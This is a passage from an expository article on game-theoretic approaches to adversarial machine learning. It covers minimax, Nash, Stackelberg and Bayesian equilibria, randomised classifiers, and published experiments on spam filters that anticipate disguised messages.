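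### Adversarial training

Adversarial training applies the same idea to neural networks, often to protect image classifiers against small changes that a person wouldn't notice. The score of a neural network isn't linear in its input, so there is no simple formula for the worst change. A typical method repeats three steps:

1. Take some training examples and the current network.
2. For each example, search for a small change that raises the loss as much as possible, usually by following the slope of the loss.
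3. Adjust the network to lower its loss on the changed examples.

The search in the second step can miss the worst change, so the network may train against a weaker adversary than the minimax problem assumes. *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* (2026) gives this as a reason many consider the method less reliable. The method protects against attacks the developers anticipated, but a new kind of attack may still succeed. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) points out that training may not converge to an equilibrium even when one exists.

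### How much pessimism costs

Minimax can be too pessimistic when goals only partly conflict, as Brückner and colleagues argued with their profit-seeking fraudster. In an invented example, a light filter is worth 4 to the operator against ordinary advertising, and a strict filter is worth 2. Against a sender who swamps the service with garbage that sells nothing, the light filter is worth 0 and the strict one 1. The minimax choice is the strict filter, because its worst case is 1 rather than 0. But a sender who only wants to make money will never send the garbage, so the operator gives up 2 points to guard against it.

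The case for minimax is that the operator doesn't need to know what the sender wants. To compute a Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium, the operator must specify the sender's loss and transformation cost, and may get them wrong. If the sender turns out to be a competitor who wants the service to fail, the light filter is useless.

Minimax still needs a limit on what the adversary can do. Without one, an adversary could turn any spam message into an exact copy of a legitimate one. If the limit is too tight, real attacks exceed it, and if it is too loose, the filter ignores useful evidence. In their spam tests, Brückner and colleagues let the adversary delete up to 25 words from each spam message, a limit they chose by trying different values on held-out mail. Minimax therefore requires a guess about the adversary's abilities instead of its motives, which suits an operator who knows the technical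 constraints better than the business behind the spam.

### One filter and two channels

A minimax strategy may still perform badly if the learner can't randomise. Suppose an attacker can send a malicious file through either of two channels, and the operator can inspect only one. Inspection detects the file with probability 0.9 on the first channel and 0.6 on the second. The operator wants the probability of detection to be high, and the attacker wants it to be low.

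| | Attacker uses channel 1 | Attacker uses channel 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator inspects channel 1** | 0.9 | 0 |
| **Operator inspects channel 2** | 0 | 0.6 |

If the attacker knows which channel the operator inspects, it uses the other one, and the operator detects nothing. The game, like Loiseau's monitoring example, has no equilibrium in pure strategies.

Now let the operator inspect channel 1 with probability p. An attack through channel 1 has a detection probability of 0.9p, and one through channel 2 has 0.6(1 − p). The lower of these is highest when they are equal:

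0.9p = 0.6(1 − p), so p = 0.4.

The operator then detects the file with a probability of 0.36, whichever channel the attacker uses. Tossing a fair coin would guarantee only 0.30, since the attacker would choose channel 2. The operator inspects channel 1 less often because inspection works better there, so fewer inspections are enough to make it as unattractive as channel 2.

The attacker can also protect itself by randomising. If it uses channel 1 with probability 0.4, the operator detects the attack with probability 0.36 whether it inspects channel 1 (0.9 × 0.4) or channel 2 (0.6 × 0.6). Neither player can gain by changing only its own probabilities, so the two random choices form a Nash equilibrium.

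### When the order of moves stops mattering

In pure strategies, moving first is a disadvantage in this game. If the operator commits first, it detects nothing. If the attacker commits first, it chooses channel 2, and the operator detects the file with probability 0.6. When both can randomise, the detection probability is 0.36 in either order, provided the first player reveals only its probabilities.

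John von Neumann proved in 1928 that this holds for every two-player zero-sum game with finitely many choices. *On the O(1/T) Convergence of Alternating Gradient Descent-Ascent in Bilinear Games* (2025) states the theorem as saying that such a game always has an equilibrium in mixed strategies and a single value, whichever player's problem comes first. In 1952, Irving Glicksberg extended the existence result to games with infinitely many choices. *DUEL* (2026), a paper on training two competing models to reason about images, uses a version that requires closed and bounded sets of choices and a continuous payoff. A filter that either blocks a message or lets it through doesn't have a continuous payoff, because the result jumps at the boundary.

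The operator can safely publish the probabilities but must keep the draw itself hidden until the adversary has moved. An attacker who learns that the operator drew channel 1 today will use channel 2, and the guarantee of 0.36 no longer holds. The guarantee also applies to each attempt separately. If the attacker can send three copies and the operator makes a new draw for each, the probability of catching all three is only about 5%.

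A learner with a huge number of possible models doesn't have to mix all of them. *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* (2025) uses the fact that, when payoffs lie between 0 and 1, an even draw from

k = ln(N)/(2γ²)

defences is enough to come within γ of the game's value against each of N attacks. For a million attacks and γ = 0.1, k is about 691. For a trillion attacks, it is about 1,382. The same paper uses von Neumann's theorem to show that one of two things must be true for a given standard of performance. Either some random mixture of defences comes as close to the standard as desired against every attack under consideration, or some random mixture of attacks keeps every defence below it.

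### When an average filter beats a random one

Randomising doesn't help in every game. Suppose two linear filters give a spam message scores of 3 and −1. If the learner picks one by tossing a coin, its expected logistic loss is (0.05 + 1.31)/2 = 0.68. A single filter with the average of their weights gives the message a score of 1 and a loss of 0.31.

The same comparison holds for any convex loss and any change to the message, including the worst one. A learner with a linear filter and a convex loss can therefore replace any random choice of weights with their average without doing worse. The adversary can do the same if the objective it minimises is convex in the features. *On the Convergence of Min-Max Langevin Dynamics and Algorithm* (2024) studies a class of zero-sum games in which the players may choose any distributions, but in the only equilibrium each player makes one fixed choice.

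Randomising can help when the loss isn't convex. The number of errors is one such loss, since a filter is either right or wrong about each message. If two filters fail on different messages, choosing between them at random can ensure that no message is certain to fool the learner, while averaging them into a single filter may not.

### Randomised prediction games

Malware authors already insert random strings into their code, and spammers pad messages with random dictionary words. Rota Bulò and colleagues extended the static prediction game to let both players randomise their moves. Earlier work had suggested that an attacker who is unsure which classifier it faces must change its data more to get the same expected success rate.

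In the main version of their game, the learner chooses a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, then draws the weights from normal distributions. The attacker does the same for each feature of each message. Both know the expected costs but not the result of the other's draw. The learner uses the hinge loss, and the attacker uses the same loss with the true classes swapped. The attacker's loss isn't the negative of the learner's, so the game isn't zero-sum.

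The players can't choose any distribution they like, so the general theorems on mixed strategies don't guarantee an equilibrium here. Rota Bulò and colleagues prove that one exists if two conditions hold:

- The expected costs are continuous.
- Each player's expected cost is quasi-convex in that player's own parameters, which means that the parameters with a cost below any given level always form a convex set.

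Their support vector machine meets both conditions, though its equilibrium isn't guaranteed to be unique. They also extend the equal-curvature theorem to randomised players.

They compared their classifier with an ordinary support vector machine, the Nash support vector machine and the invariant support vector machine on three kinds of data:

| Data | Features | Training examples | What the attacker could change |
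|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (1 against 3, and 6 against 7) | 784 pixels | 1,000 | Brightness of pixels |
| Email from the TREC 2007 collection | 1,000 words | 1,000 | Presence of words |
| PDF files, some with malware | 114 keywords | 1,000 | Keywords, by adding only |

The PDF attacker could only add keywords because removing parts of a malicious file might stop it from working. The researchers set each classifier to flag 1% of legitimate examples as malicious, then measured how many malicious examples it caught as the attacker made larger changes. They averaged the results over five repetitions.

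Without an attack, all four classifiers caught almost every malicious digit. Under attack, the randomised classifier performed about as well as the Nash classifier on 1 against 3, and about as well as the invariant classifier on 6 against 7. On email, only the randomised and invariant classifiers were more robust than the ordinary one. The same two did best on PDF files under attack, though they caught slightly fewer malicious files when there was no attack.

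These results don't show that randomness caused the difference. Both players' losses are convex, so a larger spread can't lower a player's expected loss, and it increases the penalties. Each player therefore does best by randomising as little as the rules allow, which in the tests was a variance of 0.000001 for the learner's weights and 0.001 for the attacker's features. The simulated attack also started from a known list of weights, so it didn't measure how much hiding the random draw helps.

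A more likely explanation, at least for email, is that the randomised and invariant classifiers spread their weights more evenly, which forced the attacker to change more words. Rota Bulò and colleagues offer this explanation and leave open what role randomness played. They also capped the average size of each weight in their own classifier, and the cap alone may have evened out the weights.

The invariant classifier was one of the two best on email and PDF files, even though it is the minimax method, which is supposedly too pessimistic. But the tests favoured it, because the simulated attacker knew the classifier and did as much damage as the limit allowed. The researchers had also tuned every classifier for average performance against such attacks.

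### Mixed equilibria for adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input with a small change designed to make a classifier fail. Pinot, Ettedgui and colleagues (2020), in *Randomization matters. How to defend against strong adversarial attacks*, treat defence against such examples as a zero-sum game over the number of errors. The adversary knows the classifier and can move each example by at most a distance ε.

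If changes carry no penalty, the game can have a trivial equilibrium in pure strategies. The adversary pushes every example towards the decision boundary, even those it can't get across, and the learner can do no better than leave the boundary where it is. Pinot and colleagues then penalise the adversary, either for each example it moves or for how far it moves each one. The adversary now moves only examples that start within ε of the boundary, and takes them to the other side. This removes the positive examples from the strip on the positive side of the boundary, so the learner does better to label that strip negative. The adversary then does better to change its attack. The learner's relabelling is much like what Dalvi and colleagues' second filter did with mail that looked like undisguised spam.

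Pinot and colleagues prove that no equilibrium in pure strategies exists with either kind of penalty on the attacker. They also prove that for every fixed classifier, some random mixture of classifiers does better in the worst case. Their method builds such a mixture by adding a second classifier to an existing one. On CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten categories, the mixture classified 55% of images correctly under one strong attack and 53% under another, compared with 42% and 35% for adversarial training.

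These percentages depend on the attacks the researchers tried. Most proposed defences have turned out to offer only limited protection against more sophisticated attacks, according to *On the robustness of randomized classifiers to adversarial examples* (2021), which extends earlier guarantees by Pinot and others to a broad class of randomised classifiers.

Pinot and colleagues' adversary doesn't randomise, but Meunier, Scetbon and colleagues (2021) let both sides randomise in *Mixed Nash Equilibria in the Adversarial Examples Game*. In their introductory example, half of all examples are negative and lie at 0. The rest are positive, split equally between −1 and 1. The adversary can move each example by at most 1. The learner has two classifiers, one that labels everything below −½ positive and one that labels everything above ½ positive.

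Without an attack, each classifier gets a quarter of the examples wrong. If the learner uses the first one and the adversary knows it, the adversary moves the negative examples to −1 and moves the positive examples from −1 to 0. The positive examples at 1 are already on the wrong side, so the classifier gets every example wrong. The second classifier fails in the same way.

If the learner tosses a coin, the adversary can still move all the positive examples to 0, where both classifiers get them wrong. But it has to move each negative example to −1 or 1, and either move fools only one classifier. The expected error rate is ½ + ½ × ½ = ¾. If the adversary always moved the negative examples to 1, the learner could use the first classifier every time and lower the error rate to ½. So the adversary needs to toss a coin too, and then neither player can gain by deviating.

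The example also shows how much the benefit depends on the available classifiers. A classifier that labelled every input negative would have an error rate of ½ under any attack, which is better than the coin toss.

Meunier and colleagues then prove that if both players can randomise, the value of the game is the same whichever moves first. This holds for bounded losses that meet a mild continuity condition, which error counting also satisfies for ordinary neural networks. The adversary has an optimal strategy. An optimal mixture of classifiers may not exist for the learner, but it can get arbitrarily close to the value. Without an attack, a mixture has no advantage over fixed classifiers.

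The learner must hide which classifier it draws. Without seeing the draw, the adversary chooses the change that maximises the average loss over the possible classifiers. If the adversary could see the draw, it could maximise the loss for that particular classifier, and the learner would face the average of these maximum losses. In the example, the error rate would return to 1.

### Smoothing, and what recent work says

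*Geometrically Constrained Learning I* names two broad approaches to robustness: adversarial training and randomised smoothing. Smoothing also uses randomness, but in a different way from a mixed strategy. The method adds random noise to an input many times, classifies each noisy copy, and returns the most common label. *Training robust watermarking model may hurt authentication!* (2026) gives the definition as

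g(x) = the class c for which P(h(x + ε) = c) is highest,

where h is the original classifier and ε is now the noise.

Apart from sampling error, the smoothed classifier g always gives the same answer to the same input, so the learner has no random draw to hide from the adversary. In return, the method can guarantee that no change within a certain distance of x will alter the label. A mixed strategy would classify one noisy copy of the input and return that answer, so a label with a probability of 30% would be returned 30% of the time. Smoothing would never return that label if another had a probability of 70%.

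*Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving (Review)* (2025) calls smoothing an accepted and feasible method for large datasets, but *Geometrically Constrained Learning I* is more cautious about using it alone. Adding enough noise to average out the small regions where a classifier fails also causes many new errors once the classifier is more complex than a linear one. Neither of these recent papers settles whether a hidden random choice between classifiers would do better, because smoothing involves no such choice.

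## Tests on spam filtering

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tested Stackelberg filters on archived email, and in 2012 Brückner and colleagues tested Nash filters on the same archives. They wanted to know whether a filter trained to anticipate an adversary works better on later mail than an ordinary one.

### Four collections and one score

The researchers used four collections and sorted each by date.

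| Collection | Messages | Features | Period |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers' mail from an email service provider | 169,612 | 541,713 | June 2007 – April 2010 |
| Public mailing lists, plus spam from a spam trap | 128,117 | 266,378 | April 1999 – May 2006 |
| The researchers' own mail and newsletters | 108,178 | 582,100 | August 2005 – March 2010 |
| TREC 2007, a public test collection | 75,496 | 214,839 | April – July 2007 |

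Each feature records whether a message contains a certain word or other string of characters. In the main tests, the researchers drew 200 spam and 200 legitimate messages from the 4,000 oldest in a collection and trained a filter on them. They did this 20 times for each method. They then split the newer messages into 20 consecutive blocks and ran the filters on each block without retraining.

They scored the filters by F-measure, the harmonic mean of precision (the fraction of blocked messages that are spam) and recall (the fraction of spam that the filter blocks). If T is the number of spam messages caught, M the number missed and B the number of legitimate messages blocked, then

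F = 2T/(2T + M + B).

A filter that catches 90 of 100 spam messages and blocks 5 legitimate ones scores 180/195, or about 0.92. Spam makes up 65% to 77% of these collections, according to Brückner's dissertation, so a filter that blocked everything would score between 0.79 and 0.87 on mail with the same proportion of spam. The score also counts a blocked invoice and a missed advert as equally bad, although the blocked invoice usually matters far more to the operator.

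### Whether the algorithms agree

In the 2012 paper, Brückner and colleagues first tested the uniqueness theorem. With equal cost factors, the theorem guarantees a single equilibrium if the product of the two regularisation strengths, ρ_L ρ_A, is at least 1. They drew 400 messages, ran extragradient descent from one random starting point and the line search from another, and measured the distance between the resulting weights. They repeated this ten times for each setting.

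The two algorithms always reached the same weights, up to rounding error, when the product was 2 or 1, and also when it was ½ or ¼, which violates the bound by a factor of 2 or 4. At the two lowest settings, both below ¼, some runs didn't converge or moved toward different equilibria.

The values of those two settings are unclear. The researchers write that they broke the bound by factors of 8 and 16, but their chart's legend lists products of 1/16 and 1/64, which would be factors of 16 and 64. Brückner's dissertation has the same mismatch. These runs therefore give an operator some reassurance up to a factor of 4, but they don't show exactly where problems start.

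### The number that held-out mail could not supply

To compute either equilibrium, the operator needs a value for ρ_A, which sets how expensive it is for the sender to change a message.

Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate ρ_A from data. They trained on messages from the oldest 2,000 with many combinations of ρ_L and ρ_A, and tested each combination on messages from the next 2,000. They hoped that spammers would have changed their mail a little by then, so that the best setting on this held-out mail would also work well on future mail.

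Tuning on held-out mail worked reasonably well for the learner's own parameter, ρ_L, but failed for ρ_A, which had almost no effect on the F-measure on that mail. Both parameters had a much stronger effect on the later test mail. The researchers concluded that ρ_A is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from after the change or some other knowledge of the sender. For the remaining tests, they fixed it at 8 for Nash logistic regression and 2 for the Nash support vector machine, because these values generally did best on the held-out mail over a wide range of ρ_L.

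This is probably the most important practical result in the paper. The theory assumes that both players know both cost functions, but in these tests an operator with thousands of labelled messages couldn't work out how easily the sender could change its mail. An operator who picked a bad value for this would find out only after the new spam had arrived.

Brückner and Scheffer had even less information for tuning the filters in their 2011 tests. They tuned each method by five-fold cross-validation, training on four fifths of the sample and testing on the remaining fifth, until each fifth had been used for testing. All 400 messages came from the same early period, so this procedure could reveal very little about how senders would change their mail later. Any advantage of the Stackelberg filters in those tests is therefore unlikely to come from an accurate estimate of the senders' costs.

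### Against a sender who plays the equilibrium

Brückner and colleagues couldn't be sure that real spammers play a Nash equilibrium, so they also simulated one who does. The learner received one sample of 400 messages and the sender another. The learner trained both an ordinary filter and a Nash filter. The sender either left its messages alone or changed them according to the equilibrium. The table gives the average F-measure over 100 repetitions. LR stands for logistic regression and SVM for support vector machine.

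| Collection and method | Ordinary filter, unchanged mail | Nash filter, unchanged mail | Ordinary filter, changed mail | Nash filter, changed mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider, LR | 0.957 | 0.924 | 0.912 | 0.925 |
| Provider, SVM | 0.955 | 0.939 | 0.928 | 0.939 |
| Mailing lists, LR | 0.987 | 0.984 | 0.958 | 0.976 |
| Mailing lists, SVM | 0.987 | 0.985 | 0.961 | 0.976 |
| Private, LR | 0.961 | 0.944 | 0.903 | 0.912 |
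| Private, SVM | 0.961 | 0.957 | 0.932 | 0.936 |
| TREC 2007, LR | 0.980 | 0.979 | 0.955 | 0.961 |
| TREC 2007, SVM | 0.979 | 0.981 | 0.960 | 0.968 |

The Nash filters did better on changed mail in every row, and the ordinary filters usually did better on unchanged mail. The sizes of the gain and loss varied a lot between datasets. On the provider's mail, Nash logistic regression lost 0.033 when the sender did nothing and gained 0.013 when the sender changed its mail. It therefore gives a higher average score only if the equilibrium change is more than about 72% likely, since 0.033/(0.033 + 0.013) ≈ 0.72. On the mailing lists, the loss was 0.003 and the gain 0.018, so the change needs to be only about 14% likely.

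The test favours the Nash filters because the simulated sender has the loss function and transformation cost that the learner assumed, and plays its part of the equilibrium even when the learner uses an ordinary filter. A sender who could examine the ordinary filter might do it more harm, and one with different costs might make changes that the Nash filters weren't designed to handle. The results show that the method works as intended, but they can't show whether spammers behave like the simulated sender.

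### Filtering later mail

The chronological test used mail from real senders. For each of the 80 blocks (20 from each collection), Brückner and colleagues compared every pair of methods with a paired t-test at the 5% level and counted each significant difference as a win. Each cell lists the Nash filter's wins, then its losses.

| | Ordinary LR | Ordinary SVM | SVM with trigonometric loss | Invariant SVM |
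|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Nash LR** | 59:5 | 57:8 | 70:2 | 57:5 |
| **Nash SVM** | 71:2 | 65:2 | 74:2 | 57:3 |

Against each other, the Nash support vector machine won 30 blocks and Nash logistic regression 22.

The third column is a control for the loss function, since the Nash support vector machine uses the trigonometric loss instead of the usual hinge loss. A filter with the same loss and no adversary was the worst of the six methods. It lost 53 blocks to the ordinary support vector machine and won none. The Nash support vector machine's advantage must therefore come from training on the messages as the imagined sender would change them.

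The invariant support vector machine, the minimax method in this test, did clearly worse than both Nash filters. Against the ordinary support vector machine, it won 20 blocks and lost 30. This fits the argument that a filter built for the worst case sacrifices too much performance when senders only want their mail delivered.

The win counts are less decisive than they look. The t-test compares 20 filters of each kind on the same block, so it shows that a difference doesn't depend on which 400 messages the researchers happened to draw, but not that the difference would appear in another collection of spam. The researchers also test the same 20 filters on every block of a collection, so the 80 comparisons are repeated tests on four collections.

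On one of those histories, TREC 2007, the methods performed about equally well, with the Nash support vector machine slightly ahead. Brückner and colleagues attribute this to the short collection period of about three months, during which the mail probably changed very little.

### Does it matter who moves first?

The 2011 paper includes three Stackelberg filters, each with a different assumed loss for the sender. Brückner and Scheffer counted wins and losses in the same way.

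| Sender's loss in the Stackelberg filter | Ordinary LR | Ordinary SVM | Invariant SVM | Nash LR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic | 57:5 | 69:6 | 30:18 | 16:14 |
| Linear | 48:6 | 54:6 | 23:20 | 17:33 |
| Worst-case | 29:0 | 50:8 | 10:39 | 2:57 |

With a logistic loss, the Stackelberg filter beat Nash logistic regression on 16 blocks, lost on 14, and did not differ significantly on the other 50. The test couldn't really have settled which order of moves is more realistic, because the senders of the archived emails neither saw these filters nor tried to predict them. The assumed loss mattered more than the order of moves. The worst-case version did better than the ordinary filters but far worse than Nash logistic regression.

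The ranking of the two ordinary filters reversed between the 2011 and 2012 papers, which used the same four collections. In 2011, logistic regression beat the support vector machine on 44 blocks and lost on 6. In 2012, the support vector machine won on 40 and lost on 2. The invariant support vector machine beat the ordinary one on 64 blocks and lost on 2 in 2011, but won on only 20 and lost on 30 in 2012, though the method had changed from guarding against the rescaling of features to guarding against their removal.

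Brückner's dissertation repeats the Stackelberg comparison with the later results for the ordinary filters. The counts among the three Stackelberg filters match those of 2011, which suggests that he recomputed only the other methods. The logistic Stackelberg filter still leads the ordinary filters, beating logistic regression by 68:5, the support vector machine by 63:5 and the invariant support vector machine by 56:1. A different set-up can reverse a result of 44:6, so narrower results such as 16:14 deserve little weight.

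### More data and longer running times

The researchers trained filters on 50 to 3,200 messages from the provider to see how the advantage depends on the amount of training data. In both papers, most of the game-based filters clearly beat the ordinary ones when trained on few messages, and the gap narrowed as the number of messages grew. The worst-case Stackelberg filter had no clear advantage.

The Nash filters also took much longer to train, up to 150 times as long as the corresponding ordinary filters when the line search was used. Extragradient descent was slow too. Among the Stackelberg filters, the one with a linear loss was the fastest, as expected, since the sender's response in that model has a simple formula.

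The filters help most when labelled mail is scarce, but a large email service has plenty of it, and training on that much mail takes the most computation. Brückner acknowledges that practical filters learn from millions of messages with hundreds of thousands of features, and that not all of his methods can be applied directly at that scale. If the sender can change every feature of every message, it has 100 billion numbers to choose for a million messages with 100,000 features each. The test results give a stronger reason to use the filters at a small operator, or at a new service that has only a few hundred labelled messages.

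### What the imagined sender changes

The model lets the sender alter legitimate mail as well as spam, so Brückner and colleagues measured how much of each the sender changes at equilibrium. The table gives the average number of words added and deleted per spam message.

| Collection | Nash LR: added | Nash LR: deleted | Nash SVM: added | Nash SVM: deleted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | 22.5 | 31.2 | 17.9 | 23.8 |
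| Mailing lists | 8.6 | 10.9 | 6.9 | 8.4 |
| Private | 24.3 | 11.2 | 15.6 | 7.3 |
| TREC 2007 | 15.0 | 11.4 | 11.1 | 8.4 |

In legitimate messages, which usually have low scores already, the sender added and deleted at most one word each on average.

The Stackelberg filter with a logistic loss gave similar results. At ρ_A = 4, the sender added 14.6 words to each spam message and deleted 17.6. At ρ_A = 1,024, both numbers were below one. Changes to legitimate mail fell from about 1.5 words added and 1.5 deleted per message to none.

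These figures add up the changes in feature values, which the model allows to be anywhere between 0 and 1, so they aren't counts of whole words. For example, 22.5 additions could be a tenth of a word added in 225 places. The papers don't compare the predicted changes with the changes spammers made over the same years, which would have been a more direct test of the model.

The paper plots how the changes depend on ρ_A, with ρ_L set to 1/400 and ρ_A running from about 1 to 100. The product of ρ_L and ρ_A therefore lies between 0.0025 and 0.25, which violates the uniqueness bound by a factor of 4 to 400. Over most of that range, there may be other equilibria with different changes.

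### Senders who never saw the filters

Some senders of the archived messages were trying to get past the filters of the time, so part of the change in the mail was adversarial, but none of it was a response to the filters in the test. The chronological results therefore measure resistance to drift, meaning gradual change in the data from any cause. The small differences on TREC 2007, where there was little time for drift, fit this reading. Resistance to drift is useful, but a filter that did well in this test could still fail once spammers began to study it.

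The comparison also leaves out retraining, the usual remedy for drift. The mailing-list collection covers seven years, but the filters were trained only on messages from the first 4,000. The tests therefore don't show how much of the advantage would remain against an ordinary filter trained on recent mail.

Another experiment in Brückner's dissertation hints at what changed in the mail. In it, the learner moves second and reweights the old messages to match 400 unlabelled ones from each later block. Brückner compared four ways of choosing the weights with plain logistic regression and found a significant improvement only on the mailing lists.

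One possible reason is that uneven weights waste data. If half of 400 messages get a weight of 2 and the rest get 0, the learner in effect has only 200. For most of the methods, the effective sample typically shrank by 20% to 50%. But it also shrank on the mailing lists, where reweighting helped, so this can't be the whole explanation. Brückner suspected that later spam was about new things. If the old spam advertises watches and the new spam advertises drugs, no weighting of the old messages will make them look like the new ones. If Brückner was right, some of the drift came from new products, which the model doesn't describe because its sender only disguises old messages by rewording them.

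The ranking was different in the later experiments by Rota Bulò and colleagues. Their simulated attacker responded to the finished filter, whereas the sender in the four-way test had to choose its changes without seeing the filter. On their email, which also came from TREC 2007, the invariant support vector machine did better than the Nash version, which had beaten it 57 to 3 on archived mail.

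## When the players do not know each other's costs

To compute a Nash or Stackelberg equilibrium, an operator has to specify a sender's cost of changing a message, but Brückner and colleagues couldn't get a usable value from thousands of labelled emails. An operator without one can guess a value and treat it as certain, or assign probabilities to several values. Bayesian games and adversarial risk analysis both use probabilities, but they differ in how much the adversary has to know about those probabilities.

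### A game against several possible adversaries

In a Bayesian game, a player can have private information, called its type, that affects its costs. The other players know only how likely each type is. In the standard version, which John Harsanyi introduced in 1967, all players assign the same probabilities to the types (the common prior), and all of them know that they do. A strategy is a rule that assigns a choice to every type. In a Bayesian equilibrium, no type of any player can lower its expected cost by changing its choice while the other players keep their strategies.

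Großhans, Sawade and colleagues (2013), in *Bayesian Games for Adversarial Regression Problems*, use a Bayesian game to model a learner who predicts a number and doesn't fully know the adversary's objective. With squared losses, the costs are:

C_L = Σᵢ c_L,i · (w · ẋᵢ − yᵢ)² + ‖w‖²

C_A = Σᵢ cᵢ · (w · ẋᵢ − zᵢ)² + Σᵢ ‖ẋᵢ − xᵢ‖²

As in the wine example, yᵢ is the true value and zᵢ is the prediction that the adversary wants. The numbers cᵢ measure how much the adversary cares about each prediction. The adversary knows them, but the learner knows only their distribution, q. Facing weights w, an adversary with a given list of cᵢ changes each example to

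ẋᵢ = xᵢ − [cᵢ(w · xᵢ − zᵢ)/(1 + cᵢ‖w‖²)] · w.

The learner doesn't know which of these changes to expect, so it minimises its average cost over q.

Suppose an insurer predicts a customer's medical costs from a single feature, x = 1. The true value is 1 and the customer would like the prediction to be 0. The insurer thinks that c is either 1 or 9, with equal probability, and c_L is 1. The customer's best response to a weight w is to report ẋ = 1/(1 + cw²), and the insurer's best response to the two possible reports is

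w = E[ẋ]/(E[ẋ²] + 1),

where E is the average over the two types. Both equations hold at w ≈ 0.428. The customer reports 0.845 if c = 1 and 0.378 if c = 9.

Großhans and colleagues compared the Bayesian strategy experimentally with ordinary linear regression, a Nash strategy and a minimax strategy. In the insurer example, regression that ignores manipulation gives a weight of 0.5. A Nash player has to settle on one value of c, and the equilibrium weight is 0.489 for c = 1, 0.416 for the average, c = 5, and 0.372 for c = 9. The weight for c = 5 differs from the Bayesian weight because the customer's report doesn't change in proportion to c, so using the average c gives a different result from averaging over the possible customers. The difference is small here, and the insurer would lose very little by using the average.

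### Uniqueness and computation

Großhans and colleagues give conditions for a unique Bayesian equilibrium when the losses are squared. Guo, Jordan and Lin (2021), in *A Variational Inequality Approach to Bayesian Regression Games*, extend the result to other convex, smooth costs, including the logistic loss. Their main condition is the strict monotonicity that Rosen used for ordinary games, now averaged over the adversary's types. For any two different pairs of strategies, (w, σ) and (w′, σ′), where σ(c) is the change that type c makes, they require

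E[(g(w, σ(c)) − g(w′, σ′(c))) · ((w, σ(c)) − (w′, σ′(c)))] > 0.

Here g is again the vector of slopes of the two players' costs. If the condition holds and each player's set of choices is closed, convex and bounded, there is exactly one equilibrium. Because the condition involves an average, there can still be exactly one equilibrium when a type's own game violates it, provided that type is improbable enough.

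Finding the equilibrium is harder than in the ordinary game, because the adversary's strategy is a whole function. Großhans and colleagues used graduated optimisation, which starts with a smoothed version of the problem and removes the smoothing in stages. Guo and colleagues point out that this method has no guarantee of convergence. They offer two methods that do, one of them for a finite list of K types. In each round, that method

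1. draws one type at random, according to the prior
2. takes a small step downhill on the learner's cost, as if the adversary were of that type
3. takes a small step downhill on that type's cost, and leaves the other types' changes as they are.

With 400 examples, 1,000 features and ten types, the problem has about four million unknowns, but each round updates only about a tenth of them. Under a stronger monotonicity condition, the expected squared distance to the equilibrium after t rounds shrinks in proportion to 1/t.

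For an adversary with a squared loss, Guo and colleagues also suggest a shortcut, which is to substitute the formula for ẋᵢ into the learner's cost and minimise the result over w. They present this as a way to compute the Bayesian equilibrium, but a learner who does this accounts for how the adversary will react to its weights, as a Stackelberg leader would. In the insurer example, the shortcut gives a weight of about 0.30, not 0.428. If the customer sees the weight before reporting, 0.30 is the insurer's best choice and lowers its expected cost from 0.738 to 0.701, but it isn't an equilibrium if they move at the same time.

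Classification is also difficult because the number of possible classifiers is doubly exponential in the number of features, as Dalvi and colleagues had noticed. Loiseau and Roussillon (2021), in *Scalable Optimal Classifiers for Adversarial Settings under Uncertainty*, let the defender choose any classifier against an attacker with an unknown objective. They show that threshold classifiers with only a few parameters are enough to describe the equilibria, so the defender doesn't have to search the full set.

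### Forecasting the attacker instead

Adversarial risk analysis advises one player, here the learner, instead of searching for an equilibrium. It treats the adversary's choice as an uncertain event that the learner should forecast. Because the adversary has aims, the learner bases the forecast on a model of the adversary's decision. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Rios Insua, Naveiro and colleagues, 2020) describes the approach for attackers who see the learner's choice, attackers who don't, and attackers who have partial information.

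Naveiro, Redondo and colleagues (2018) worked it out for spam filters in *Adversarial classification: An adversarial risk analysis approach*. They assume that only spammers change their messages and that the training mail is clean. The filter then works as follows:

1. Train a naive Bayes filter on the clean mail, to estimate how common spam is and how likely each combination of words is in spam and in legitimate mail.
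2. When a message arrives, list the original messages that a spammer could have turned into it.
3. For each original, simulate many spammers. Draw at random how much each one gains if the message gets through, how much it loses if the filter blocks the message, what it pays per changed word, how much it likes risk, and how likely it thinks the filter is to block each version.
4. Let each simulated spammer choose the version with the highest expected utility, P · U(blocked) + (1 − P) · U(through), where P is its own estimate of the chance of being blocked.
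5. Count how often the spammers turned that original into the message that arrived. This share estimates the probability of the disguise.
6. Weight each original by this probability, add up the evidence for spam, and choose the label with the higher expected utility for the operator.

For example, suppose a message contains only the words "prize" and "meeting". Among every 1,000 messages in the clean mail, six legitimate messages and two spam messages contain just these two words, and 40 spam messages contain only "prize". A filter that ignores the spammer estimates a 25% probability of spam (2 out of 8). If 30% of the simulated spammers add "meeting" to a "prize" message, and none alter a message that already has both words, the expected number of spam messages with both words rises from 2 to 14, and the probability of spam rises to 70% (14 out of 20).

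Whether to block the message depends on the operator's utilities. In one setting that Naveiro and colleagues tried, a correct decision is worth 1, missed spam −1 and a blocked legitimate message −5. Blocking is then better only if the probability of spam is above 75%, so this message goes through. The filter would block it if more than 40% of the simulated spammers used the disguise, so the outcome for borderline messages depends on what the operator assumes about spammers.

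### A test with one added word

Naveiro and colleagues tested the method on Spambase, a public collection of 4,601 emails, of which 1,813 are spam. They recorded the presence of 54 words and allowed the spammer to add at most one of them to each message. They trained on three quarters of the emails, tested on the rest, and repeated this 100 times with different splits. Rios Insua and colleagues report these averages:

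| Filter | Test mail | Accuracy | Spam missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive Bayes | Unchanged | 88.6% | 19% |
| Naive Bayes | Attacked | 76.1% | 50% |
| Risk analysis | Attacked | 91.9% | 17.7% |

The risk analysis filter blocked 1.9% of legitimate mail. The published figure for naive Bayes is 68%, which must be a misprint, because a filter that blocked so much legitimate mail couldn't reach an accuracy of 88.6%. A rate of 6% to 7% would fit the other numbers.

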